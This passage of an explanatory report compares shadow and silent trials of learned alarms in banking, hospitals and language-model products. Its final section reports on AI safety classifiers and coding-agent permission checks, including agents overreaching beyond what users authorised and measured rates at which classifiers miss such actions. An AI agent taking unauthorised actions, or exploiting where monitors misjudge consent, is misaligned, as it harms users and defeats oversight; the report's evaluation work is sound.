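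Generative AI and AI agents are outside the scope of the April guidance. In November 2026, the OCC published a framework to help examiners assess them, including in fraud detection (OCC, 2026). The framework suggests judging risk by the possible consequences of a failure rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a shadow model poses little direct risk until somebody acts on its output.

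Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the framework creates no new expectations for banks but suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An overall agreement rate measures only average performance.

### When the shadow model finds a crime

Suppose a US bank runs a model in shadow for a month, and the model flags 4,000 customers that the rules didn't. The bank can't tell whether the model is finding crime or raising false alarms unless investigators examine those customers. If they find suspicious activity, the bank generally has to report it, even though it was only testing the model.

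US banks normally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after they first detect facts that may justify one. Under the federal examination manual, this period does not necessarily start when a system flags a transaction for review, but the manual recommends a prompt review wherever possible. A bank that leaves thousands of alerts unread throughout a six-month trial would struggle to show that it followed this advice.

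Reviewing a sample reduces the work but does not solve the problem. If investigators examine 200 of the 4,000 customers and find suspicious activity in 40 cases, the bank has 40 reports to file. It also has good reason to expect about 760 more among the 3,800 customers it hasn't examined. The bank has a list that includes those 760 customers but doesn't know which ones they are.

The 2018 statement helps with only part of this problem. It limits what supervisors will infer about the old rules, but does not excuse a bank from reporting what it finds. The words "not necessarily" and "not automatically" also leave the agencies free to act if a pilot exposes a serious gap, and the statement does not bind prosecutors. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that enforcement agencies still focus on wilful misconduct. A bank that knowingly ignores a list of suspicious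 customers is more vulnerable to an accusation of wilful misconduct than a bank whose rules never identified them.

US agencies proposed rules in April and July 2026 that would focus supervision and enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports that in June two members of Congress urged the Treasury's financial crime agency to adopt a final rule that would let banks use AI throughout their anti-money-laundering programmes. The proposals would probably protect a bank whose shadow run finds a handful of missed cases, but they are less reassuring for the bank with 800, because that many could be evidence of a systemic failure.

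A bank that tests the model on old data still has a duty to report, since past activity can also require a SAR. HSBC's system analyzes 24 months of transactions, and the backlog after its launch suggests that it found a lot of older activity at once. A bank can keep the work manageable by starting with one region or type of customer and having enough investigators ready before the run begins.

Acting on the shadow model's alerts also affects the comparison. If the bank closes an account because of an alert, the rules can no longer flag that customer a month later. The log will then show a case that only the model caught, although the rules might have caught it too. The bank can still estimate how much earlier the model detects such customers by running both systems on the records of older accounts that stayed open.

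## Silent trials and outcome studies in hospitals

Hospitals have published more about testing learned alarms than carmakers or banks have about their systems. Some ran a model silently, then turned on its alarms and counted deaths. A few randomly assigned wards, beds or patients to the alarm. Their results let readers compare findings from silent trials and old records with what happened once staff could see the output.

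### The rules that hospitals already use

Many hospital rules add up points. The UK's Royal College of Physicians recommends the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which nurses calculate from routine measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level. According to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, abnormal values add points, up to a total of 20, and a score of 7 or more requires an urgent review by a senior clinician. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute (2 points), with an oxygen saturation of 93% (2), a pulse of 115 (2) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1), scores 7. With a pulse of 110, the same patient would score 6, which is below the threshold.

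Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has its own criteria. One of them, qSOFA, is positive when a patient has at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress in sepsis prediction models* that such scores are quick to use at the bedside but rely on few variables. They add that most are better suited to assessing groups of patients than to early prediction for individuals.

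Drug-interaction alerts use a list of drug pairs to warn doctors when they prescribe a drug that is paired with one the patient already takes. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. People who see many needless warnings start to dismiss them all, which is known as alert fatigue. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with NEWS2, which produces many false alarms.

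### From old records to live data

A silent trial tests the model on each patient's electronic record as it stands when the doctor has to decide. Old records are more complete than live ones, so a test on them may include information that wasn't available at the time, such as a lab result that arrived hours later or a correction to a wrong value.

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, measured the difference at Stanford. Each of their 12 models predicted whether a blood test would come back abnormal, and ran when a doctor clicked to order the test. They ran the models silently for five weeks in early 2023, spending less than $300 on cloud computing. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

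All 12 models did worse on live data than on old records. Their scores fell by between 0.01 (calcium) and 0.08 (sodium). Corbin and colleagues give three possible reasons: patients or practices may have changed since the training data ended in 2021, some inputs in the research database were not available live, and the translation between the two databases was imperfect.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay more than three days. The model ran silently for six months in 2024, on 1,052 admissions. The paper calls the results consistent with the earlier test, but accuracy fell from 88% to 78%, so the error rate nearly doubled. The published figures imply that short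 stays, which the model recognised less often, were more common in the silent trial. That can't explain the whole decline, because the share of short stays it recognised fell from 79% to 70%, and the share of long stays from 91% to 82%.

*The silent trial*, a 2022 paper by Kwong and colleagues, reports the worst decline. The AUC of a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found changes in the infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys affected, and the format of the images. They corrected for these changes and tested the model on two further silent datasets.

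| Model | Measure | Old records | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blood-test models, Stanford | Average AUC | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Length of stay, Great Ormond Street | Accuracy | 88% | 78% |
| Blocked kidneys in infants | AUC | 0.90 | 0.50, then 0.85–0.91 after corrections |

A silent trial can also succeed technically without measuring accuracy. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model produced a daily risk estimate for all scheduled heart outpatients in Amsterdam. The model predicts death or unplanned admission within two years, so the team must wait that long to learn how many of the live predictions were right. The published AUC of 0.77 comes entirely from old records.

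*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues, found that the trials overwhelmingly reported the AUC and similar technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians found in practice or examined how staff would use them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that methods varied greatly and that clear guidelines were lacking.

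### CHARTwatch's ten silent months

CHARTwatch is a learned warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, designed to predict which patients on the 78-bed general medicine ward will die or need intensive care. Every hour, it uses their age, sex, lab results and vital signs to sort them into low, medium and high risk. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's silent period in unusual detail.

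The team started the silent run in November 2019 and planned to launch four months later. During those months, the hospital replaced its test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, with a more sensitive one. CHARTwatch was trained on results from the old test, so the team had to rescale the new results. Earlier versions also used medication records and nurses' notes, but the database connections for these were unreliable. The team removed both inputs and found no loss of performance.

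When COVID-19 arrived, the general medicine ward took most of the hospital's COVID-19 patients who didn't need intensive care. The hospital rearranged the ward, moved some patients to other units and formed new teams. CHARTwatch had to keep finding the right patients and alerting the right doctors, so the CHARTwatch team extended the silent period by six months. It switched the alerts on for two of the seven medical teams in August 2020, and the whole system was live by 20 October.

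The silent period also gave a more realistic estimate of false alarms than old records had. Clinicians had said they would accept about two false alerts for every correct one. The team used old records to choose a threshold at which 40% of alerted patients were expected to die or move to intensive care, a closely monitored unit or palliative care. The figure was 31% on data from the silent period, or 2.3 false alerts for every correct one, and 27% after launch, or 2.7. Part of the second decline may reflect successful treatment, because an alert counts as false if staff respond in time and the patient recovers. The AUC for death or intensive care changed little, from 0.79 in the silent period to 0.76 after launch.

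### The 2024 outcome study

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) then compared deaths during CHARTwatch's first 19 months of use with deaths during 43 months before it. Among patients not receiving palliative care, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of admissions. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 26% lower, a figure also reported in Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024).

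"Reduces" is stronger than this design can support. Much else changed between the two periods, most obviously because of the pandemic. The system would have classed about 39 patients a month as high-risk in the earlier period but only about 25 in the later one, so the number of patients or how ill they were must have changed. Adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

Verma and colleagues therefore also looked at heart, lung and kidney units in the same hospital that had no alerts. Deaths there fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts this background change from the change on the general medicine ward. It estimated a 21% reduction in deaths, but the 95% interval ran from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase, so the study is compatible with either a large benefit or no benefit.

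The study's outcome, "non-palliative" deaths, could also fall even if nobody lived longer. CHARTwatch sent the palliative care team a daily list of newly high-risk patients so that more of them could receive end-of-life care where appropriate. If more dying patients moved to palliative care as a result, their deaths would no longer count towards the outcome. The hospital also used the risk groups to assign experienced nurses to the sickest patients. The study therefore evaluates the whole programme, not just the model.

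A silent period can make a before-and-after study stronger. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes how Winslow and colleagues ran a model silently for ten months, spent two months introducing it and then used its alerts for another ten. The alert threshold stayed the same, so they could compare patients whose alerts were seen by staff with those whose alerts nobody saw. Deaths fell significantly among flagged patients, but they also fell among patients the model never flagged, which suggests that at least some of the improvement came from training, new procedures or greater attention to deterioration.

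The same caution applies to a larger study from July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the Deterioration Index, a learned score from the electronic records company Epic. The odds of death fell by about 24% before adjustment and by 18% after it, so recorded differences between the patients account for some of the change. The hospitals had also spent several years preparing, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*, and the alerts went straight to rapid response teams.

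### Models and rules on the same patients

None of these studies shows whether a learned model is better than a points score. For that, researchers need to run both on the same patients, which they have mostly done with old records.

*MEWS++* compared a learned model with the Modified Early Warning Score, an older score related to NEWS2, on 157,984 hospital stays. The model detected 81.6% of the patients who died or needed more intensive care within six hours, and it correctly raised no alert for 75.5% of the others. Its sensitivity was 37% higher than the rule's and its specificity 11% higher. But only 3.4% of cases ended in death or a move to more intensive care. In 1,000 cases at that rate, the model would raise about 265 alerts, of which about 28 would be correct, so it could exhaust the staff even if it were clearly better than the rule.

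Learned models don't always outperform scores calculated by hand. When researchers ran six warning scores on the same 362,926 hospital encounters, eCART, a learned model whose developers took part in the comparison, identified more deteriorating patients with fewer false alarms than any other score. But the original NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, significantly outperformed Epic's learned Deterioration Index. RWJBarnabas Health associates that index with fewer deaths. If the hospitals' alerts did save lives, the index may still be useful when a trained team responds to it, and NEWS might have done as well with the same team.

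For prescribing, the clearest comparison is a study of MedAware, a learned system that flags prescriptions that look unusual for a given patient. Ronen Rozenblum and colleagues (2020) ran it on old outpatient records from two Boston hospitals. It raised 10,668 alerts, and the hospitals' existing rules would not have raised 68.2% of them. Reviewers read the charts for a random sample of alerts and judged 79.7% clinically valid. The overlap between the new alerts and the valid ones is unknown, but if the sample was representative, at least about 48% of all alerts were both (68.2 + 79.7 − 100). These figures don't show how many of the rules' valid warnings MedAware would have missed, so they support adding MedAware to the rules rather than replacing them.

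Gad Segal and colleagues reported in 2019 that MedAware, in live use at an Israeli hospital, raised alerts on only 0.4% of prescriptions, and that 43% of the alerts led to a change in the patient's orders. Doctors often override conventional drug alerts, so 43% is a good response rate.

### Epic's sepsis model, then and now

The best-known failure of a learned alarm is Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals had bought by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it in 2021. On 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

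Later work at Michigan suggested that even this result overstated the model's performance. When Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The model had apparently been relying on signs of the doctors' suspicion in the record.

Both tests evaluated the first version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a new version that relies less on doctors' orders and uses a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and it began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 result is therefore poor evidence about the current model, but still a good reason for each hospital to run its own silent trial. The clinical trial listing site Syfrah describes a silent trial that began in June 2026 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia,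 where researchers are running three sepsis algorithms in the background on emergency patients to find out which is the most accurate and useful.

Even the old model could help in the right setting. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. One group had the model's flag in their records and an automatic message sent to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The message gave a specific person a task, which may have mattered more than the flag's accuracy.

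### What silence removes

The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine site that appraised the CHARTwatch study, notes that early-warning systems vary widely in effectiveness, partly because of alarm fatigue and clinicians' engagement. A silent trial can't test either factor because clinicians don't see the alerts.

A silent trial can count alerts, which helps with design. The Mayo Clinic silently ran a rule that identifies people who may have inherited very high cholesterol. Bangash, Pencille and colleagues (2020) report the results of two versions in *An Implementation Science Framework to Develop a Clinical Decision Support Tool*. In three months, the version that fired whenever a doctor opened the patient's record did so 5,415 times for 1,440 patients. The version that sent a message when new cholesterol results arrived fired 953 times for 924 patients. From these counts, the clinic could tell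 which version would bother doctors less, but not how many doctors would read either one. Doctors the clinic interviewed said that the growing number of alerts led people to ignore or bypass them.

A silent trial also can't show whether staff will act on alerts, because they don't see them. After a CHARTwatch alert, staff were supposed to check vital signs every four hours. They did so for about 65% of alerts in the first months after launch, and later for 74%.

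Staff may also learn nothing new from a correct alert. In an article by Dorothy Brooks, one of the developers of COMPOSER, a sepsis model at UC San Diego, explains that they chose not to focus on patients who arrive with a fever, a racing heart and low blood pressure, because these cases are already clear to the treatment team. A silent trial would normally count an alert for such a patient as a success, so a model can have a high AUC mostly because of patients who would have received the right treatment anyway.

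Once staff respond to alerts, comparing the patients they acted on with those they didn't is biased against the second group. A Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, made this comparison among 2,906 patients who triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 48% of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of that group had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had little time to be reassessed and would probably be counted among the rest. Staff may also have passed over certain patients for a reason, such as an illness they could no longer treat.

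Patients just above and just below an alert threshold offer a better comparison because they are nearly alike, but only those above it trigger the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method to evaluate an alert based on Epic's Deterioration Index. Among patients near the threshold, the alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point fall in escalations of care, though the 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1. The estimate provides little evidence about the alert's effect on patients with much higher or lower scores.

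### Randomised trials of learned alerts

Random assignment removes most of these problems, because patients with and without the alert come from the same months and differ only by chance. Randomized trials have had mixed results so far.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, February 2026) is the most recent trial with a clear date. It studied a display that showed how each patient's risk was changing, based on continuous monitoring of the heart and breathing. Some beds had the display and others did not. The display didn't improve patients' outcomes, even though staff had been trained to use it. But clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the display beds, and they tended to move sicker patients into them. The researchers removed the patients who were moved from the analysis,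 which partly undid the randomisation, so the trial is only weak evidence that the display doesn't work.

In the MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, an accurate risk score almost never changed treatment. The score predicted which emergency patients would do badly with an AUC of 0.84, higher than CHARTwatch achieved either in silence or live, so it succeeded by the usual measure of a silent trial. Doctors saw the score for 644 patients and changed the treatment plan for only one, as ReachMD reports. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar whether or not doctors saw the score. They received it after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan, and they apparently saw little reason to reconsider.

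*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a large benefit from a model that learns from how nurses document their work, rather than relying mainly on vital signs. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes. The trial randomised 74 units in four US hospitals, and in half of them every nurse and doctor saw a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. Deaths included in the analysis occurred in 0.55% of 33,024 hospital stays with the icon and 0.95% of 27,869 stays without it. NEJM Journal Watch puts this at one death fewer for every 250 patients, and contrasts it with the mixed results of systems based on vital signs and lab tests.

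The way the trial counted deaths may exaggerate the benefit. The analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so it did not count deaths in intensive care after an unplanned transfer. The risk of such a transfer was 25% higher with the icon. Many of these transfers were probably the early rescues the system was meant to bring about, but the apparent reduction in deaths may partly reflect uncounted deaths after transfers. Counting all hospital deaths, regardless of earlier events, would settle this.

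*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. A model read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned one group of doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of those doctors' patients had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The relative reduction was 17%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 30%.

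One trial, at a Thai hospital, compared a learned sepsis alert directly with qSOFA and two other rule-based scores. The alert's AUC of 0.93 was significantly higher than theirs, according to the 2026 review of internal medicine. With the alert, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, up from 60.1%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The hospital was already treating most patients quickly, so even a much more accurate alert could improve little.

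Rules can also save lives when staff respond to them. The SCREEN trial, which Critical Care Reviews summarises, tested an electronic qSOFA alert in five hospitals with about 60,000 patients. The software calculated the score on every ward but hid the alert from staff until the ward was due to switch it on. After adjustment, hospital deaths within 90 days were 15% lower with visible alerts. That is close to the relative reduction in the electrocardiogram trial, but the two studies had different patients, so their results can't show which method is better.

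None of these trials randomised wards to either a learned alert or a rule-based one while keeping the response team the same. CONCERN compared its icon with usual care, and SCREEN compared showing a rule-based alert with keeping it silent. Hospitals therefore have good evidence that some alerts help and that some models predict better than NEWS2, but little direct evidence that replacing NEWS2 with a learned model would save lives.

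### When a silent model flags a patient in danger

A researcher in a silent trial may see that the model has given a patient a very high risk of sepsis when the record shows no sign that anyone has noticed. US banks generally have to report suspicious activity that a shadow model uncovers, but hospitals have no settled rule on whether researchers must report such a finding. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found that silent evaluation is still not standardised, so the response depends largely on each hospital and its ethics board.

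The main argument for staying silent is that nobody knows yet whether the model is right. Patients in the trial still receive normal care, including the existing alarms. During CHARTwatch's silent period, 17% of the patients it would have flagged died or went to intensive care. Telephoning the ward about every flagged patient would have meant about six calls for each patient who had one of these outcomes, and the staff taking the calls had no training in what the score meant. Needless alerts can do harm, for example by leading to unnecessary antibiotics. The calls would also change the outcomes the trial needs to measure.

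On the other hand, a one-in-six chance of death or intensive care is high enough that most doctors would want to see the patient. Researchers who scan people's brains for a study are normally expected to report a suspected tumour, even though they weren't looking for one. The comparison is imperfect, because a second doctor can confirm the tumour from the scan, while a risk score often summarises measurements that the patient's doctors have already seen.

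The CHARTwatch figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths a silent trial might fail to prevent. Among high-risk patients, non-palliative deaths were 10.3% before the launch and 7.1% after it. With about 39 such patients a month, ten months of silence led to around 12 avoidable deaths if the alerts caused that whole difference, and none if they had no effect. Even the 2024 study could not determine which was true, and the team knew far less in 2019. That uncertainty justified the silence, and it is also why a silent trial should end once its main questions are answered. Much of CHARTwatch's extension was spent keeping the system working during the pandemic, which is easier to defend than collecting more data out of caution.

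Many teams avoid the dilemma for individual patients by hiding the scores from everyone until later. That is still a decision about patients, and an ethics board should approve it openly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that silent studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, which seems reasonable for a model that predicts length of stay. For one that predicts cardiac arrest, the board should also ask how long the scores will stay hidden, who may look at the results early and what would make the team stop the study.

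Some findings warrant a phone call, whatever the protocol says about scores. If a researcher notices a prescription for ten times the normal dose, or a dangerous potassium level that nobody has acted on, the record shows the danger whether or not the model works. The Mayo Clinic's cholesterol alert is a less clear case. After the three-month test, the clinic kept the alert silent until it could run a clinical trial. None of the 1,440 patients was in immediate danger, and their doctors could already see the cholesterol results. But the alert applied a simple rule to a measured value, and effective treatment exists, so the case for silence was weaker than for an unproven prediction. The clinic could have sent the doctors a single letter without much damage to a later trial.

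A stepped-wedge trial, the design that SCREEN used, reduces the conflict. Every ward starts with the alert silenced, then wards start receiving it in random order until all of them have it. The silent months provide the comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of this kind in South Korea. It will also avoid the flaw in the earlier Korean study, because each group of patients will get the alert at a randomly assigned time, regardless of how staff respond to it.

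## Reports from language-model products: learned filters and permission checks

A filter in a language-model product refuses a message or stops a command before anyone reviews it, unlike a hospital alert, which staff can ignore. The simplest filters are hand-written. A keyword filter refuses any text that contains a listed word. A deny list contains requests or commands the system must refuse, and an allow list contains those it may accept without further checks. Software agents (language models that run commands and edit files) also have fixed permission prompts, which require the agent to stop and ask the user before certain kinds of action.

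Hand-written rules check the form of a request, but the danger often depends on its meaning or circumstances. A keyword filter that blocks "kill" rejects a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process and allows a threat that uses other words. The same upload command can send code to a company's private storage or to a public website. A learned classifier can take into account the whole conversation and where the code is going.

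A team that replaces a rule with a classifier gives up the rule's fixed, readable boundary. The classifier's answer may change with the wording of the conversation, and its boundary moves whenever the team retrains it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the security company Sangfor that a largely automatic system retrains for a new threat within 16 to 24 hours. A shadow run of such a filter can soon be out of date. Monitoring the live filter helps, but the monitor needs testing too. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that a monitor for changes in traffic raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic unless its operators recalibrated it on representative data.

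### Filters that ran in shadow first

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a new safety classifier for its Claude models in shadow on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier version had refused 0.38%, although the two versions ran on different traffic. A low-compute first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a more accurate second stage, which cleared all but about one in 110 of them.

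The flag rate gives an upper bound on false alarms without any labelling, because even if every flag was wrong, the system flagged only about 0.05% of harmless exchanges. It gives no upper bound on misses, so Anthropic tested for those separately by having people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's filter for its customer-facing agents. Each agent has a plain-language list of the requests it should handle. A language model compares every message with the list and answers with one word, "allow" or "block". Staff can read and edit the list, but they can't be sure how the model will interpret it.

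Each change to a list must first pass offline tests on three sets of cases: clear-cut "golden" cases, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of real traffic. Engineers exclude the examples that prompted the change, and their near-duplicates, from these tests. After a human review, they run the new list in shadow on sampled traffic, then use it for some live decisions, and finally replace the old list. If the new list causes trouble, they restore the previous version.

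Pal and colleagues warn against treating disagreement between the shadow list and the active one as an error rate. To estimate errors, they have a stronger model judge real messages without seeing the filter's decision. Reviewers then decide the cases where the two differ and check a sample of those where they agree, which can reveal mistakes that the filter and the model share. In production, the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block. The paper gives no sample sizes for these figures, so it is hard to know how precise the second is.

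The team also compared allow lists with deny lists on its own benchmark. The filter caught 83.3% of requests outside the agent's job with a first draft of the allow list, but only 14.5% with a deny list alone. Adding the deny list to an improved allow list caught slightly more but raised false alarms from 3.6% to 8.2%. The benchmark favours the allow list, because the team labelled its cases from the same list that the filter used. The difference is still plausible, since nobody can list everything a ride-booking assistant shouldn't discuss.

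Speed limited the choice of model, because every message has to wait for the filter. Uber chose a model that let through 15% of hostile test requests and took 95 milliseconds. Another candidate let through 7%, but it took 150 milliseconds, which missed the company's target.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal gateway that handles language-model requests from more than 12,000 developers. New spending limits run in shadow first, so that a faulty one can't cut off the whole company. If the gateway can't evaluate a limit, it only logs the error in shadow, but it refuses the request once the limit is in force. A team reading the shadow log therefore has to count these errors as refusals. If evaluation failed on 0.2% of requests, for example, users would lose one request in 500 once the limit took effect.

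For some uses, PayPal's gateway also searches prompts for personal and payment data, using pattern rules and a learned detector. If this check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request.

### Twenty-six quiet days

The developer of the monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* wrote down the conditions for leaving shadow deployment before reading the shadow data, whereas teams usually decide whether a shadow run went well after seeing the results, when they already want to launch. The monitor could leave shadow deployment if it had no unfixed systematic false alarm, had either caught a real fault or raised no alarms, and made no language-model calls on quiet days.

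The monitor qualified for enforcement because it raised no alarms for 26 days after the repair of its hand-written repetition rule. The developer reasoned that a detector that raises no alarms adds no noise. That is a good argument that enforcement will do no harm, but a detector that can't detect anything would also qualify.

By the rule of three, 26 days without an alarm are compatible with a false alarm about every nine days. Misses are a bigger worry, because the rules caught none of the four fabrications in an offline test that used types they weren't written for. The monitor then spent 12 days in enforcement without raising an alarm. The developer had committed in advance to reporting precision as undefined if this happened, and did so rather than present the absence of false alarms as a success.

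The switch to enforcement involved two faults that nobody could have found in any shadow log. Shortly before launch, the developer found that the setting meant to turn enforcement on never reached the program, which would have stayed in shadow without anyone noticing. The second fault was found on the first day of enforcement. The program added its alarms after preparing the input for the quality score, so they couldn't affect the score, even though the daily report showed them affecting it. A team can catch both faults by sending a known bad case through the live system immediately after the switch.

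### Classifiers in place of permission prompts

The existing safeguard for coding agents is a fixed prompt that asks a person for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show one before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions instead of the user.

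Fixed rules still apply before the classifier does. The agent may always read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action.

The classifier has a fast first stage that Anthropic tuned to block too much, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one blocks. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees. But it also released some dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9%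 to 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that somebody had noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. A deny rule for the overwrite command would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the command for users who had explicitly asked for it.

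OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that keeps the same sandbox and approval policy but has a second agent, instead of the user, review requests to go outside the sandbox. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so only three actions interrupted the user.

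The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which measures only agreement with users. It also refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overreached. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect it to provide guarantees.

### Comparing the classifier with the person who clicks

Anthropic then compared its classifier with people in a study of 1,053 paid testers, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

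Of the commands that both judged, the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Both allowed another 110. Asking these testers as well, and blocking any command that either rejected, would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. But fatigue clearly contributed to their misses, because the share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study is strong evidence that the classifier beats an inattentive person on obvious dangers. It did not test careful reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

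Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work or habits could explain part of the gap.

An independent test produced a far worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 253 of Claude Code's actions on tasks with deliberately unclear instructions. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions the user had not authorised, and it blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones.

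| Check | Dangerous cases used in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic overreach | Not given | 9.7% |
| Claude Code | Commands planted among testers' prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
| Claude Code | Real overreach in employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Claude Code | Overreach in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

The ambiguous tasks targeted the classifier's main weakness, which is judging what the user has agreed to, so the 81% miss rate is a poor estimate for ordinary work. The test also dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because the fixed rules had already allowed them, and that only 91 of all 142 actions did reach it. The classifier missed 70% of those 91.

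Users' own rules can leave bigger gaps. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode suspends only the broad rules. It also always blocks some actions. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

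In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version starts in auto mode on every plan. If the mode isn't available, the session goes back to manual prompts.

### Combining a model with rules

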